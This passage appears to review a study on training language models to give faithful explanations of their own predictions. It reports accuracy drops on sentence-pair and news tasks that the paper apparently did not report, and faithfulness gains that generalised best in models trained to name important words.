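Accuracy dropped significantly on some tasks, although the paper reports no significant drop. On sentence pairs, it fell by 2 to 16 points with every kind of explanation. On news topics, one kind of explanation lowered it by about 22 points in both models. With 5,000 test texts per task, these differences are too large to be chance.

The gains generalised best in models trained to name words. Training them to name one word also made their explanations more faithful when they could name several. For the 13B model on sentiment, faithfulness in that setting rose from 23.4 to 43.5 per cent. Training the same model on sentiment alone improved the faithfulness of its explanations by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news topics. Models trained to redact or replace a word showed little consistent improvement on new tasks.

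Training on one kind of explanation also helped with the others. For example, a model that had learned to name the most important word became better at rewriting a text to reverse its own prediction. The words it named also suited the task, with "hate" and "love" common for sentiment and "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it had learned more than a fixed list of words. But a user still can't tell whether an explanation is faithful without removing the named word and running the model again.
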